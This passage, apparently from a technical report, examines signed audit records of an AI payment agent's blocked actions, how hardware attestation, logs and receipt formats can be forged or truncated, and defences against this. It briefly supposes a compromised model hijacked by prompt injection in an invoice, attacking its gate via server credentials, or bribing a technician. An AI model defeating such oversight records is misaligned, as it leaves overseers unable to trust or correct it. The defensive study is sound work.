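AMD designed its attestation keys to limit the damage from flaws in old firmware. Each processor contains a secret root seed and hashes it repeatedly, with fewer repetitions for newer firmware. In simplified form, the value for firmware version *v* is

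seed_v = H^(255 − v)(root seed)

where the exponent is the number of times the processor applies the hash. Version 20 gets a value that the processor has hashed 235 times, and version 21 gets one hashed 234 times. Someone who steals version 20's value can hash it once more to get version 19's, but cannot run the hash backwards to get version 21's. An attestation key stolen through old firmware therefore cannot sign a report that claims newer firmware.

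The scheme fails if the root seed itself leaks. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted it using only software from EPYC Milan, the first generation of AMD processors with SEV-SNP. An attacker with the seed can forge reports for every firmware version, including ones AMD has not yet released. AMD replied in April 2026 that it saw no need for action, because the attack depends on another attack that exploits an already disclosed flaw. That reason is weak because the flaw is in startup code that AMD cannot change after manufacture, and the hashing scheme was supposed to contain this kind of flaw. A cautious reader would reject reports from Milan processors, whatever firmware version they list.

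Two further attacks interfere with the processor's startup, when the processor fills in a table of which virtual machine owns each part of memory. Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026), in *FABRICKED*, used one of these attacks to read and change a victim's memory and to forge attestation reports. AMD scheduled fixes for November and December 2025, and its *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* lists the version numbers to look for in an attestation report. On Milan, someone with the root seed could forge those numbers too.

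*Mior* (2026) describes a separate flaw with similar results. The attacker needs control of the hypervisor and the BIOS, the firmware that starts the server. The attack also uses a device such as a graphics card, which servers that run language models usually have. In one test, the researchers copied a harmless virtual machine's measurement into a malicious one. In another, they read and changed protected memory in all 1,000 attempts, according to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026).

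*SKYFALL* describes how privileged software can recover data that a confidential virtual machine leaves in the processor's cache. The researchers recovered a disk-encryption key this way after changing the test machine's kernel to pause while the key was in the processor's registers, its small working memory. They expect that a real attacker could instead step through the program until the key appeared there. A signing key also passes through the registers when a gate signs a record.

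A hardware maker can also choose an insecure hash function. In February 2025, Google found that AMD's processors used one to check signatures on microcode, the low-level code that controls how a processor carries out instructions. According to the blog Unmitigated Risk, attackers could therefore load malicious microcode on machines with SEV-SNP. The hash function must resist collisions here for the same reason as in a payment record. AMD released an update, and a virtual machine can confirm from its attestation report that the host has installed it.

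### Leaks from separate security chips

A dedicated chip avoids the server's memory bus but can still leak its keys. In EUCLEAK (2024), Thomas Roche of NinjaLab recovered signing keys from Infineon security chips by measuring their electromagnetic emissions. The duration of one step in the chips' ECDSA signature calculation depended on a secret number. The attack needed a few minutes with the opened device and roughly $11,000 of equipment. It affected login keys and a small HSM from Yubico, as well as TPMs with the same Infineon software. Yubico replaced that software in newer products, but owners of the older login keys could not update them. The flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years, through about 80 high-level security certifications.

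*Hello Again* (2026) describes Winbond flash memory chips that leak the key used to authenticate a counter that should only go up. If a gate relied on such a chip for its sequence numbers, its owner might be able to restore an older state and have the gate sign a second record numbered 2317. The signing key would stay secret, but the numbering could no longer be used to detect a replaced record unless someone outside had kept the original.

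### What one stolen attestation key can sign

A reader who accepts reports from any genuine processor depends on the security of all of them. Suppose there are 100,000 such processors, and each has a one-in-a-million chance per year of losing its attestation key. The chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^100,000 ≈ 9.5%

A reader who accepts only records signed by five particular processors faces a chance of about 5 in a million that one of their keys has been stolen. These figures are invented and assume that thefts happen at random, but a company that wants to forge records can buy a server and extract its key.

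KNOX's reader relies on an Intel report to certify the signing key. A company with one extracted Intel key could therefore create a key pair on a laptop, make up a trial full of blocked transfers, and sign a report that gives KNOX's measurement and the fabricated graph's hashes.

KNOX also requires a report from the Nvidia processor that ran the models, but this might not stop the company. Chuang and colleagues presented an Nvidia report from a different computer as their own, and passed Nvidia's attestation while running their work without enclave protection.

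The maker can revoke a stolen key's certificate once it learns of the theft. However, the machines in the TEE.fail experiments had the status "UpToDate" when their keys were stolen, so a reader who checked the status would have found nothing wrong. An attacker can use a stolen key anywhere, which makes it harder to contain than a false measurement of the kind in DDRop or Mior, where the attacker has to produce each report on a machine they have tampered with.

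### The model and the operator

How much these attacks matter depends on who wants to forge the record.

| Attack | Access needed | What an attacker could forge | Maker's fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap, TEE.fail | Memory modules and host software | Reports, with a stolen attestation key | None |
| Battering RAM | Memory modules and host software | Reports, if the attacker reads an attestation key | Integrity mode helps on newer Intel processors |
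| DDRop | One brief visit, then host software | Reports with a false measurement (Intel TDX) | Integrity mode does not prevent the forgery |
| Root seed of AMD Milan | Host firmware | Reports for any firmware version | None planned |
| Fabricked | Host software | Attestation reports | Firmware, November–December 2025 |
| Mior | Hypervisor, BIOS and a device | Reports with a false measurement | Firmware, August–December 2026 |
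| Skyfall | Hypervisor | Records, if the gate's key leaks | Microcode in August, firmware in November 2026 |
| EUCLEAK | A few minutes with the chip | Anything the chip's key can sign | New products only |

A compromised model that can only send requests to the gate, or run programs in its own virtual machine, cannot attach a board to the memory bus or control the hypervisor or the BIOS. If hidden instructions in an invoice take over the payment agent, an enclave on ordinary server hardware can be enough to keep the gate's key from the agent, as long as the barrier between the agent's programs and the gate's also holds.

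The company that owns the server has all of this access, and could defeat the enclave for the price of an interposer. It may want a regulator to believe that its gate blocked attacks that never took place, or that a failed gate worked. An operator can therefore reasonably use a record to find out what its own agent attempted, but a regulator has reason to doubt the same record.

The two threats overlap if an agent administers servers. Shen and Qin replaced the firmware on their test machine through its management controller, a small built-in computer that lets administrators work on a server remotely. An agent with those credentials could attempt the same attack without anyone visiting the machine. A company should therefore keep its agents away from the host that runs their gate. A model might also carry out a physical attack on the record by persuading or paying a technician to install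 a device.

### Replies from the makers

Intel and AMD exclude physical attacks of this kind from their enclaves' security guarantees. Intel states that its memory encryption gives limited confidentiality against someone with physical access, and no protection against changed or replayed data. Intel did not change that position in *TEE.fail* (2025), and AMD announced no mitigations in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). Chuang and colleagues report that Intel considers it impossible to change the memory encryption of existing processors with a microcode update.

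Both makers had published these limits years before the attacks, so neither broke a promise. But an enclave's main selling point is that customers need not trust the cloud provider, whose staff can reach the memory modules. The exclusions also go beyond physical attacks. Several ways for a host to trace a virtual machine's memory use are known and out of scope, according to AMD's *TDXRay*. Under the makers' terms, the reader of a record must trust whoever has custody of the server, but a standard attestation report does not identify that party.

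### Proof that a machine is in a known data centre

An ordinary attestation report looks the same whether the server is in a guarded data centre or in a garage. Flashbots' *Mind the Gap - Where TEE Attestations Fall Short* describes ways to supply the missing information. Flashbots runs services in Intel enclaves for traders on the Ethereum blockchain, who often compete with each other and do not know who operates the machines.

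Its own design, Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA), combines evidence from the chip maker with evidence from the owner of the data centre. It is a prototype on Google Cloud and works in four steps:

1. The server starts up while a TPM records hashes of its firmware and host software.
2. The TPM creates a signing key that works only if those hashes match an approved configuration. The data-centre owner vouches for the TPM.
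3. The virtual machine puts a hash of the TPM's public key into its Intel report.
4. The verifier sends fresh random numbers to both, then checks both signatures and compares the measurements that should agree.

Together, the reports tie the virtual machine to a server in a named company's data centre. In the version for rented whole servers, they also show which hypervisor the host started. The verifier trusts Intel, the TPM's maker and the data-centre owner, who must guard the building and issue correct certificates.

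DCEA assumes that the hardware keys are secret, which limits its use against TEE.fail. Someone with a stolen Intel key could rent a server in the right data centre, take its TPM's public key, and put that public key's hash into a forged Intel report. To prevent this, the verifier would also have to confirm that the Intel key belongs to a processor in that data centre.

Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement (POE) uses processor identity to show that a server belongs to a cloud provider. According to Flashbots, which draws on Intel's technical report, the provider keeps an inventory of its processors' permanent identifiers and signs a statement that a particular platform belongs to its fleet. Intel signs a separate document linking that platform to its processors. The verifier then checks the platform's identifier in the attestation report against the provider's statement. A server in someone's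 garage would have no such statement. Flashbots knew of no deployment date for POE.

POE requires trust in Intel and in the provider's record-keeping. If a thief takes a server before the provider resets it, the server keeps its identity and can still pass verification until the statement expires or the provider revokes it. POE also does not cover the host's software, so a provider could run a modified hypervisor on an endorsed machine. Chuang and colleagues mention a narrower option, in which the verifier accepts only specific processors that it knows are in secure places.

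These proofs help most when the company being examined rents its server from someone with no stake in the result. If the company owns the data centre, it can vouch for its own machines, and the proof only confirms who could have tampered with them. Proof-of-Guardrail already has a form of separation between the developer and the hardware, because a developer who rents one of Amazon's enclaves has no physical access to the machine.

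### Certified HSMs

An operator can also move the signing key from the enclave to an HSM certified under FIPS 140-3, NIST's standard for cryptographic devices. The standard has four security levels, with increasing physical protection:

- Level 1 requires production-quality components but little physical protection.
- Level 2 requires seals or coatings that show signs of tampering.
- Level 3 requires a strong enclosure and circuits that erase the keys if someone opens it.
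- Level 4 requires detection of attempts to break in from any direction, as well as protection against induced faults.

At FIPS 140-3 Level 3 or above, an attacker using an interposer like the one in TEE.fail would have to get through a casing designed to detect the intrusion. The reader trusts the device's maker, the accredited laboratory that tested it, and the US and Canadian agencies that issue the certificate. EUCLEAK is a reason for some caution about such testing. FIPS 140-3 has a section on side channels, but NIST introduced the standard's certification programme without approved tests for them.

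Certification covers the HSM but not the gate that calls it, so a company that alters its gate can still get the HSM to sign whatever the gate sends. A regulator who distrusts the company would therefore need the signer's code to run inside the HSM, under someone else's control. That party could then forge records, so the regulator would have to choose one with no stake in what the records show.

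## How an outsider checks a record

Suppose a regulator receives only the payment record and its signature, and already has the public keys of the gate, the hardware maker, and a transparency log. A transparency log is an append-only log that can prove that it contains an entry and that nobody has changed older ones. The regulator can test the signature with what it has, but the company has to supply more material for most other checks.

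| Step | What the regulator needs | What a pass rules out |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Rebuild the record's bytes | The format's rules | Two readings of one record |
| 2. Recompute the hashes | The transfer request, the policy text and record 2316 | A swapped request, policy or earlier record |
| 3. Check the signature | The gate's public key | Changes by anyone without the signing key |
| 4. Establish whose key it is | A source for the key outside the record | A record signed with a stranger's key |
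| 5. Check the hardware report | The report and the expected measurement | A key that belongs to a different program |
| 6. Check the policy's date and the record's age | A dated copy of the policy and an outside timestamp | A policy from another week, or a record written long afterwards |
| 7. Check the log | An inclusion proof and signed log heads | A record missing from the log, or a second version of the log |

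KNOX's five checks do much of the same work for a whole run.

### Four draft formats

The company and the regulator have to agree on a format before any of this works. In 2026 several developers proposed one as an Internet-Draft, a working document of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. Four of these drafts show the main choices:

- Farley (2026), in *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control*, defines a record of a decision to allow or deny a tool call. Farley's affiliation is ScopeBlind, which publishes the reference software.
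- Sahu (2026), in *Signed, Hash-Chained Action Receipts for AI Agents*, defines a short record of an action that an agent attempted. Sahu's affiliation is kriya native, and commercial macOS software already uses the format.
- Toraman (2026), in *A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts*, adapts such records to SCITT, an IETF design for registering signed statements in transparency logs. Toraman's affiliation is NordenSoft.
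- Tsyrulnikov (2026), in *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)*, ties one completed model run to the enclave that performed it. Tsyrulnikov's affiliation is Cyntrisec, whose web address forms part of the format's identifier.

Each of the four is one author's proposal, not a standard, and expires after six months unless the author renews it. The IETF's page for Farley's draft lists it as an individual document with no publication stream.

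| | Farley | Sahu | Toraman | Tsyrulnikov |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Field for a denial | Decision "deny", with an optional reason | None; an action name, free-form details and a success flag | Verdict "BLOCKED" | None |
| Canonical form | JCS | Fixed order of fields, with the details sorted | JCS, whole numbers only | Deterministic CBOR, a binary format |
| Signature scheme | Ed25519 required, ML-DSA-65 recommended for new systems | Ed25519, with an optional second signature | Ed25519 | Ed25519 |
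| Trust tiers | Four, for the agent making the request | None | None | Three classes of claim and two levels of assurance |
| Stated non-guarantees | That an allowed action ran, or that the set of records is complete | That the signer was honest, or recorded every action | That the agent was right, its inputs true, or any physical effect real | That the signing program was honest, or the model's output correct |

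Toraman's verdict identifies a blocked payment most clearly, because a checker must reject any verdict outside a list of seven values. In Sahu's format, a success flag of "false" could mean that the gate blocked the transfer or that the bank's server was down, so the regulator depends on how the company filled in the details to tell which happened. Farley's format also has a record type that distinguishes a block by policy from a refusal by the agent.

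Of these proposals, only Tsyrulnikov's defines how to tie the signing key to an enclave. Its format covers completed model runs and leaves refusals to a separate draft, so a company that wanted a hardware-backed record of a blocked payment would have to combine two of the proposals.

### Bytes, hashes and the signature

The regulator parses the record and writes it out again under the format's rules. If a record arrives in a signed envelope and the rewritten bytes differ from the received ones, Toraman requires the checker to reject it, because the displayed values may not be the ones the signature covers. Software that confuses two formats can also reject a genuine record. For example, JCS and Sahu's rules both sort field names but can order names containing emoji differently.

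A canonical form cannot restore information that the gate discarded before hashing. *CATP* gives an example from its own software, which translates requests from different coding agents into a common form. One translator joined a command's arguments with spaces, so two commands that print "a b" and "ab" became the same text and got the same hash. The test used made-up inputs and did not show that a real agent could trigger the fault. A regulator would have to read the gate's code to find such a flaw, because every hash and signature would be correct.

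Once the exact bytes are established, the regulator recomputes the action hash from the request, the policy hash from the policy text, and the link to record 2316. If the record also contains its own hash, as in Toraman's format, the regulator must recompute that too. The record's signature cannot cover this value, so someone could replace it without invalidating the signature, and anything that refers to the record by its hash would point to the wrong value.

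The signature check seems to leave no room for interpretation, but the Ed25519 standard permits two versions of the final equation:

[S]B = R + [k]A  or  [8][S]B = [8]R + [8][k]A

Here *R* and *S* are the two halves of the signature, *A* is the public key, *B* is a fixed point on the curve, and *k* is a hash of *R*, *A* and the message. The second version accepts a few signatures that the first rejects, so a dishonest signer could create a record that one regulator accepts and another rejects. Toraman therefore requires the first version. Tsyrulnikov also requires it, as part of a stricter check meant to stop anyone from turning a valid signature into a different valid one for the same message.

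Sahu allows a second signature with another scheme, which would help if someone later breaks Ed25519. The second signature is stored in extra fields that the first does not cover, so an attacker could remove it. An outsider could detect the removal using the next record, whose chain hash covers every byte of the previous record as transmitted. The latest record lacks this protection until another record follows it.

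A valid signature can also cover a record that contradicts the log. In *CATP*, a signed receipt copies fields from a log entry, and an auditor checks the two together. The experiment used a test key to sign receipts that each differed from their log entry in one field. The original checker accepted five of these receipts, which had the wrong decision, tool, reason, matched rule or time. A receipt could therefore report an approval when its log entry recorded a block. After the checker began comparing these fields, it gave the right answer in all 13 test cases, up from eight.

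### Whose key signed the record

So far the regulator knows only that the holder of some key signed the record. Sahu's records contain the signer's public key, which is convenient, but a forger could create a new key pair, sign a false record and put the new public key inside, and the signature would still verify. Sahu therefore requires the checker to compare the key in the record with one obtained through a separate channel.

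Farley forbids checkers to rely on a key inside the record unless an independent source confirms it. Farley added this rule after a public test of an earlier version showed it was needed. A checker may take the key from its own configuration or from the signer's website, if it can authenticate the site. The website is a weaker source for old records because the company can replace the key there, so a regulator should save a dated copy of the key when the gate goes into service.

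The same problem affects supporting evidence. Farley allows a record to include signed statements from others, such as a bank's statement that the payee failed an identity check. But the company could write that statement itself and sign it with a second key. The regulator should count it as independent only if the key came from a separate source and belongs to someone outside the company's control. Even a genuine statement from the bank does not mention the gate's decision, so the company could attach it to any number of records. Some designs avoid this by having the receiving service sign the whole record.

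### What the signer was running

A regulator can know who owns a key without knowing which program used it. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (Sokolov, 2026) describes this gap for agent runtimes, the software that runs an agent and records its actions. If an operator swaps the model or disables a safety filter, the runtime keeps its key and still produces validly signed records. Sokolov compares these records to a logbook that a plane's crew writes, and hardware evidence to a sealed flight recorder.

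The three roles in RATS, the IETF's attestation architecture, address the gap. For the payment record they would be:

- **Attester:** the enclave that runs the gate and produces the attestation report.
- **Verifier:** an independent laboratory, for instance, which checks the report against the measurement expected for the published gate.
- **Relying party:** the regulator, who uses the laboratory's result to decide whether to accept the record.

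The company then no longer judges its own software. This works only if someone else also supplies the expected measurement, because the company could supply one that matches a modified gate.

Sokolov tried the idea on an emulated TPM, with a small program as the verifier. The TPM signed a statement containing the platform's measurements, a hash of the recorded outcome and a fresh random number.

| Test | Result |
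|---|---|
| Unchanged platform, fresh number | Attested |
| Changed measurement for the model | Contested |
| Old statement replayed | Expired |
| Different outcome attached to a valid statement | Rejected |

The test shows only that the protocol works, because an emulator offers no hardware protection and the model's measurement was an invented value. The "contested" result would still be useful to the regulator, because it would flag a record that looks correct in every field but comes from a gate other than the expected one.

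Tsyrulnikov gives more detailed rules and requires a checker to state which of two levels it reached. The lower level covers only the record's format, its signature and the checker's own rules, such as an age limit. For the higher level, the checker must also:

1. Confirm that the hardware report contains the signing key.
2. Compare every measurement in the record with the report.
3. Decide whether those measurements are acceptable.
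4. Reject machines in debug mode or with outdated firmware, if the record is supposed to come from a production system.

On Intel's TDX, the measurements that identify the application are optional in the record. A checker that compares only the measurements it finds could approve a record that never identifies the application, so it has to require these measurements.

The hardware report usually dates from when the program started, so it does not show that the gate was still intact at 09:14. A report forged with a stolen attestation key would also pass the outsider's check.

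Tsyrulnikov also classifies each claim by how an outsider could confirm it. In the payment record, the regulator can recompute all three hashes from documents. The regulator can also compare 48,000 dollars with the 10,000-dollar limit, which shows what the gate should have decided but not what it actually decided. The regulator has to trust the gate for the time and the sequence number.

This classification shows a weak point in Farley's format. The signer fills in the optional field for whether the agent ran in a sandbox, so an auditor learns only what the signer claimed, although the draft says the field lets auditors verify that the agent was sandboxed. Tsyrulnikov reports that the IETF's attestation group removed a similar self-declared security level from an earlier proposal because a device's statement about its own security proves nothing.

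### The policy in force and the record's age

A matching policy hash shows that the company has produced the text named in the record. Whether it also shows that the gate used that text depends on when the gate computed the hash. In *CATP*, the gate computes the policy and action hashes at decision time and saves them to disk before it lets an allowed action proceed. Receipts copy those hashes. When the policy file changed after a decision, the software refused to sign a receipt against the new file, and an existing receipt failed a check against it. Making and saving each decision took a median of 85 milliseconds, and checking a receipt took 174. The guarantee holds only if the gate, its host and its signing key are trustworthy.

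Farley lets outsiders recompute the policy hash from a published bundle of files. The gate hashes each file separately, then hashes the list of file names and their hashes. If it joined the files before hashing them, two files containing "ab" and "c" would give the same hash as two containing "a" and "bc".

Farley also requires a checker to compare the policy hash with the policy in force at the time of checking. This works for a permit someone wants to use today, but not for a record of a past block. Once the manager raises the limit to 50,000 dollars, the genuine record of 12 November would fail this comparison. The regulator needs the policy that applied on that date, preferably from a copy that someone outside the company has kept. Toraman makes the policy hash optional. Without it, the record contains at most the name of a rule, which the company could later give to a different rule.

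A regulator who wants proof that the gate is working now can send it a random number and require a signed record that includes the number. As Tsyrulnikov points out, this helps only the person who chose the number, because a later auditor cannot know when it was chosen.

A regulator checking an old record wants to know when it was created. The gate's clock is poor evidence if the company controls the machine. An outside timestamp sets the latest possible date. If a transparency log accepted the record's hash at 09:20 on 12 November, the record existed by then, but the company could have fabricated it at any time before.

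### Finding one record among a million

A transparency log stores its entries in a Merkle tree. The log hashes each record, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one hash remains, called the root. For four records, Farley's draft, which follows the design of the logs that track website certificates, would give

L_i = H(0 ‖ record_i)

root = H( 1 ‖ H(1 ‖ L₁ ‖ L₂) ‖ H(1 ‖ L₃ ‖ L₄) )

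To prove that record 3 is in the tree, the log supplies two hashes, L₄ and H(1 ‖ L₁ ‖ L₂), called an inclusion proof. The regulator computes L₃ from the record, combines it with L₄ and then with the other hash, and compares the result with the root. The leading 0 and 1 stop anyone from presenting a pair of hashes from inside the tree as a record.

Doubling the number of records adds only one hash to the proof. Since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, a proof for a tree of a million records needs about 20 hashes. With SHA-256, those take 640 bytes, whereas the hashes of all the records would take 32 megabytes.

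A plain hash chain is much less convenient for checking one entry. Toraman requires a chain check to start at the first record, so the regulator would need everything up to record 2317. *CATP* shortens the chain by starting a new one for each agent every day. An auditor who asks about one action gets its full details and that day's chain up to that entry. The company doesn't have to reveal the whole log, but the auditor still learns about the agent's earlier actions that day, including the tools it used and the decisions. An inclusion proof reveals only hashes of the other records.

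### Comparing signed log heads

An inclusion proof connects a record to one root, but a dishonest log operator can maintain two trees. The operator can show the regulator a tree in which entry 2317 is the blocked transfer and show a customer one in which the same entry is a routine approval, and both trees will pass every check when checked separately.

The log operator signs a statement of the tree's size and root, called a log head. If the regulator and the customer compare theirs, they might find:

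| | Entries | Root begins |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator's log head | 1,000,000 | 7c1e |
| Customer's log head | 1,000,000 | b204 |

An append-only log can have only one root at a given size, so the two signed heads prove that the operator showed two histories, even if neither party knows which is true. If the customer's head covered 1,000,500 entries instead, they would ask for a consistency proof, a short list of hashes showing that the larger tree begins with the same million entries. The operator could not produce one for two conflicting trees without finding a hash collision.

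Someone has to compare log heads to check for a second history. Toraman warns that registering a record does not by itself protect an offline reader from a second history, and Farley leaves the exchange of log heads to other systems. A regulator could arrange for independent witnesses to collect and compare the heads.

In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) used a research prototype to test a related method, which groups events into batches and publishes each batch's root on a blockchain. They created conflicting histories at ten positions in a log of 10,000 events. Checking the hash chain and Merkle tree alone exposed none of them, while comparing the histories with the published roots exposed all ten. Both results were predictable, because each history was consistent with itself and any changed event changes its batch's root.

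Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that publishing roots for 100,000 events, in batches of 100, would cost $6,885 on the main Ethereum blockchain and $2.30 on a cheaper network built on it. They argue for a blockchain because two organisations in a dispute may never have agreed on a log to trust. A company and its regulator can agree on one in advance, and the researchers acknowledge that a transparency log may then be cheaper and simpler.

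An outside copy of the root also limits how much an operator can delete from the end of a log without being detected. *CATP* describes a test with a log of 600 entries, in which an auditor had kept the root of the first 400. The auditor could detect a cut to 350 entries, but every check passed after a cut to 550. An operator could therefore delete the record of a blocked payment unnoticed until the next root reaches someone outside the company. *CATP*'s software prepares these roots but does not publish them on a schedule.

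### Guessing what a hash covers

A company that gives customers its blocked-action records but withholds the transfer requests may still reveal those requests, because a customer can work out a request from its action hash if there are few possible requests. In the payment example, suppose a customer knows the format and the company's account number. With four-digit payee numbers and whole-dollar amounts up to 100,000, there are a billion possible requests (10,000 × 100,000). A graphics processor can hash all of them in about a second, and the request whose hash matches the record shows the payee and the amount. Sahu advises companies to record digests of sensitive content instead of the content, but a plain digest does not protect a request like this one.

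The gate can prevent such guessing by adding a random number, called a salt, before it hashes. In an optional mode of Farley's format, each field gets its own salt of at least 16 bytes, which allows at least 2¹²⁸ possible values. The salted fields form a small Merkle tree inside the record, so the company can reveal the verdict and its salt to a customer while keeping the payee hidden. The random number that makes it harder for a model to prepare colliding requests would also prevent guessing, provided the company shows it only to people entitled to see the request.

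Toraman permits a keyed hash instead, which outsiders cannot compute without the company's secret key. That stops the customer from guessing, but also stops the regulator from checking the hash. If the company hands over the key, the regulator can test guesses against every record made with it. If the company destroys the key, nobody can check those records again. A separate salt for each record avoids both problems, as long as the company keeps the salts.

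Encryption does not remove the risk either. Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt each event with its own key, so a company can decrypt three events out of 1,000 for an auditor and keep the rest encrypted. But the unencrypted part of the log includes a hash of each event's original content, and they do not describe adding a salt. Without a salt, anyone who guesses an event's entire content can confirm the guess by hashing it, even without the key.

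An optional field can undo all these precautions. The Farley draft prohibits raw tool arguments in a record but allows a digest of a tool's input to include a preview of the input's first 256 characters. The payment request is 81 characters long, so the preview would contain all of it.

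## Signing by a credential device or by the receiving service

In most of the designs so far, the company being examined also runs the program that signs its records. Two proposals from 2026 move the signing elsewhere, one to a device that holds the agent's login keys and the other to the outside service that receives the agent's call, such as a bank.

### Four possible signers

What a forger has to control depends on who signs.

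| Signer | What a forger must control | Record of a request stopped inside the company |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own process | The agent | Only the agent's word |
| A gate run by the operator | The gate or its key | Yes |
| An independent witness | The witness or its key | Yes, if the witness observes the gate |
| The service that receives the call | The service or its key | No |

In *PCM*, Ghosh (2026) measured how much a separate signer helps when one agent makes claims to another, such as that a person approved a refund. The research prototype uses a signer outside the agent to record tool calls. The receiving agent counts a claim as proven only if a party other than the sender wrote the supporting record. Of 712 false messages, the prototype accepted 10, all of which cited a software test that had passed but failed after a later change. Plain A2A, a common protocol for messages between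 agents, accepted all 712. The benchmark assumes an honest signer, so it measures protection against a lying agent but not a lying operator.

An operator can lose the benefit of a separate gate through careless configuration. Pipelock, a gate that Waldrep develops, signs its decisions in a separate process. Waldrep explains in *Mediator Receipts* that if the operator runs Pipelock under the agent's user account, a compromised agent may be able to reach the key, which makes the records no more trustworthy than ones the agent signs itself. *aiAuthZ* avoids this by running its gate on a different machine.

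Sardianos, Pla and colleagues (2026), in *HANSARD*, propose independent witnesses at five points an agent must pass to act, including model calls and tool calls. The witnesses keep their keys in enclaves and number each channel's entries, so an omitted entry leaves a gap. However, whoever runs part of the logging system could still collude with the company. Sardianos and colleagues conclude that nobody can defeat a colluding recorder within one organisation's systems and that only contradictions with other organisations' records can expose it, which is a good reason to involve the bank.

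### Agent Authenticator

Coding agents often log in to services with their users' access tokens, and anyone who copies one can use it from another machine. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) proposes replacing these tokens with hardware-held keys, much as passkeys replace passwords for people. Ganesan, an independent researcher, has published a design but not yet built a full version.

The authenticator is a program that runs with separate privileges from the agent and keeps its keys in a TPM, an enclave or similar hardware. A person first signs a mandate, which lists the services and actions open to the agent, the actions that need fresh approval, and an expiry date. A payment would then work as follows:

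1. The agent asks to make a payment, and the bank sends a fresh random value.
2. The runtime that launched the agent takes the bank's address from the live connection, so the model cannot substitute another.
3. The authenticator compares the request with the mandate and, if the mandate requires it, asks a person for approval.
4. The authenticator signs an assertion, a statement that covers the address, the random value, the action and the mandate's hash.
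5. The bank checks the assertion and issues a short-lived access token that works only with the agent's key.

If the mandate allows payments of up to 10,000 dollars, the authenticator refuses to sign for the 48,000-dollar transfer. The agent then cannot log in to the bank to make the transfer, so the authenticator serves as the gate. Each time it signs or refuses, the authenticator records the agent, the mandate, the action, the target and the outcome. For a refusal, the outcome shows whether the request was outside the mandate, the address was wrong, the credential had been revoked or a person had refused.

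The records are this detailed only if the bank requires a new assertion for every payment. Otherwise, one access token might cover several payments. Ganesan ties the token to the agent's key with DPoP, a standard under which the key signs a short proof for each web request. The proof covers the request's address and method but not its contents, so the authenticator could detect that the agent was making payments but not the amounts.

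### The evidence key and the chain head

The agent can repeatedly get the authenticator to sign logins. If the same keys also signed the records, the authenticator would run the risks of a signing oracle, so Ganesan uses a separate evidence key for the records. The authenticator replaces this key at the end of each time period (epoch). The design calls for the key to be forward-secure, so that someone who steals the current key cannot sign records for earlier epochs. This is usually done by erasing each old key. After the DigiNotar break-in, by contrast, investigators had to allow for backdated certificates.

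The records form a hash chain, and each assertion carries the hash of the latest record, called the chain head. Suppose the authenticator handles three requests, and each assertion carries the head from just before it:

| Record | Request | Outcome | Chain head the bank receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | Pay 2,000 dollars | Signed | h₅₀ |
| 52 | Transfer 48,000 dollars | Refused | None |
| 53 | Pay 6,500 dollars | Signed | h₅₂ |

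After the third request, the bank holds h₅₂. If the company later deletes record 52, its remaining records can no longer produce that hash. The bank therefore has evidence of the refusal without learning what the agent asked for.

Until the third request, however, the company could delete record 52 unnoticed. *BioFirewall* (2026), a design for screening AI agents' requests in biology, notes that a chain is still valid after its last entries are cut off. If the refused transfer was the agent's last request of the day, no later assertion would carry the record's hash to the bank. Ganesan's authenticator also periodically registers chain heads with a transparency log, so the company could delete the record unnoticed only until the next registration.

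Ganesan does not list the chain head among the fields that an assertion's signature covers, and without a signature the runtime could replace the head on its way to the bank. The checks that Ganesan prescribes for services also do not include storing the head, so a bank that followed them exactly would keep no evidence.

### Heartbeats

If no new records appear for an hour, the agent may have made no requests, or someone may have stopped the authenticator. A heartbeat, a signed message sent at regular intervals, lets an outsider distinguish the two. Ganesan includes one in the design but does not specify its interval, contents or recipient.

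AWS already offers something similar. Its CloudTrail service logs activity in a customer's cloud account and delivers a signed digest file every hour, according to AWS's *CloudTrail digest file structure*. Each digest contains the hashes of that hour's log files and the signature of the previous digest. After an hour without activity, AWS still delivers a digest, with an empty list of log files, so that a quiet hour doesn't look the same as one whose digest someone deleted.

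A heartbeat reveals an interruption but not what happened during it. In an example from AWS, a customer turns validation off at noon on 2 January and on again at noon on 10 January. AWS produces no digests for the log files of those eight days, and the next digest has no link to the earlier ones. A late digest can have an innocent cause, such as a service outage or a mistake in the customer's storage permissions.

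For the authenticator, each heartbeat should contain the chain head and the number of records, and go to someone outside the company. With an hourly heartbeat, the company could delete at most the last hour's records without contradicting an outside copy.

Ganesan writes that a host administrator can stop the authenticator only by leaving a provable gap. That is true if the administrator just stops the program, but on a machine with a TPM, they might instead replace it with an altered copy that has the same access to the evidence key. The copy could send heartbeats on time and sign records of refusals that never happened. Ganesan excludes administrators from the threat model and acknowledges that they can defeat the check on which program is requesting a signature. The cloud version offers more protection because it releases keys only to an environment with the expected measurement.

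The authenticator also does not detect actions that need no login, such as editing a local file. The runtime can report these actions, and the authenticator labels the entries as runtime-reported because the agent's own software produced them. If a sandbox stops the agent from deleting the company's invoices, the record of that block is therefore only as reliable as the runtime.

Ganesan reports no measurements, but compares the design with five real incidents and judges that it would have blocked three and contained two. In one of those three, malicious versions of the software package Nx collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines. Under the design, those machines would have had no credentials on disk to steal. These judgements concern the theft and misuse of credentials and do not test the signed records.

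Many services would also have to change how agents log in. Ganesan cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers (programs that connect models to tools), of which 53% relied on fixed keys or tokens and only 8.5% used OAuth, a login standard that the design builds on. If a service does not change, the authenticator can obtain an old-style token through a broker, hide it from the model and still record the action. But the service receives no assertion, so it gets no chain head and cannot act as a witness.

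### Notarized Agents

Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, has the receiving service sign. Figuera, also an independent researcher, has built a prototype of the protocol, which is called Sello. It distinguishes the agent's owner from the operator who runs the agent's software. A call works as follows:

1. The agent presents an authorisation token that contains the owner's public encryption key. The token issuer's signature prevents the agent from substituting another key.
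2. The service checks the token, then performs the action or refuses it.
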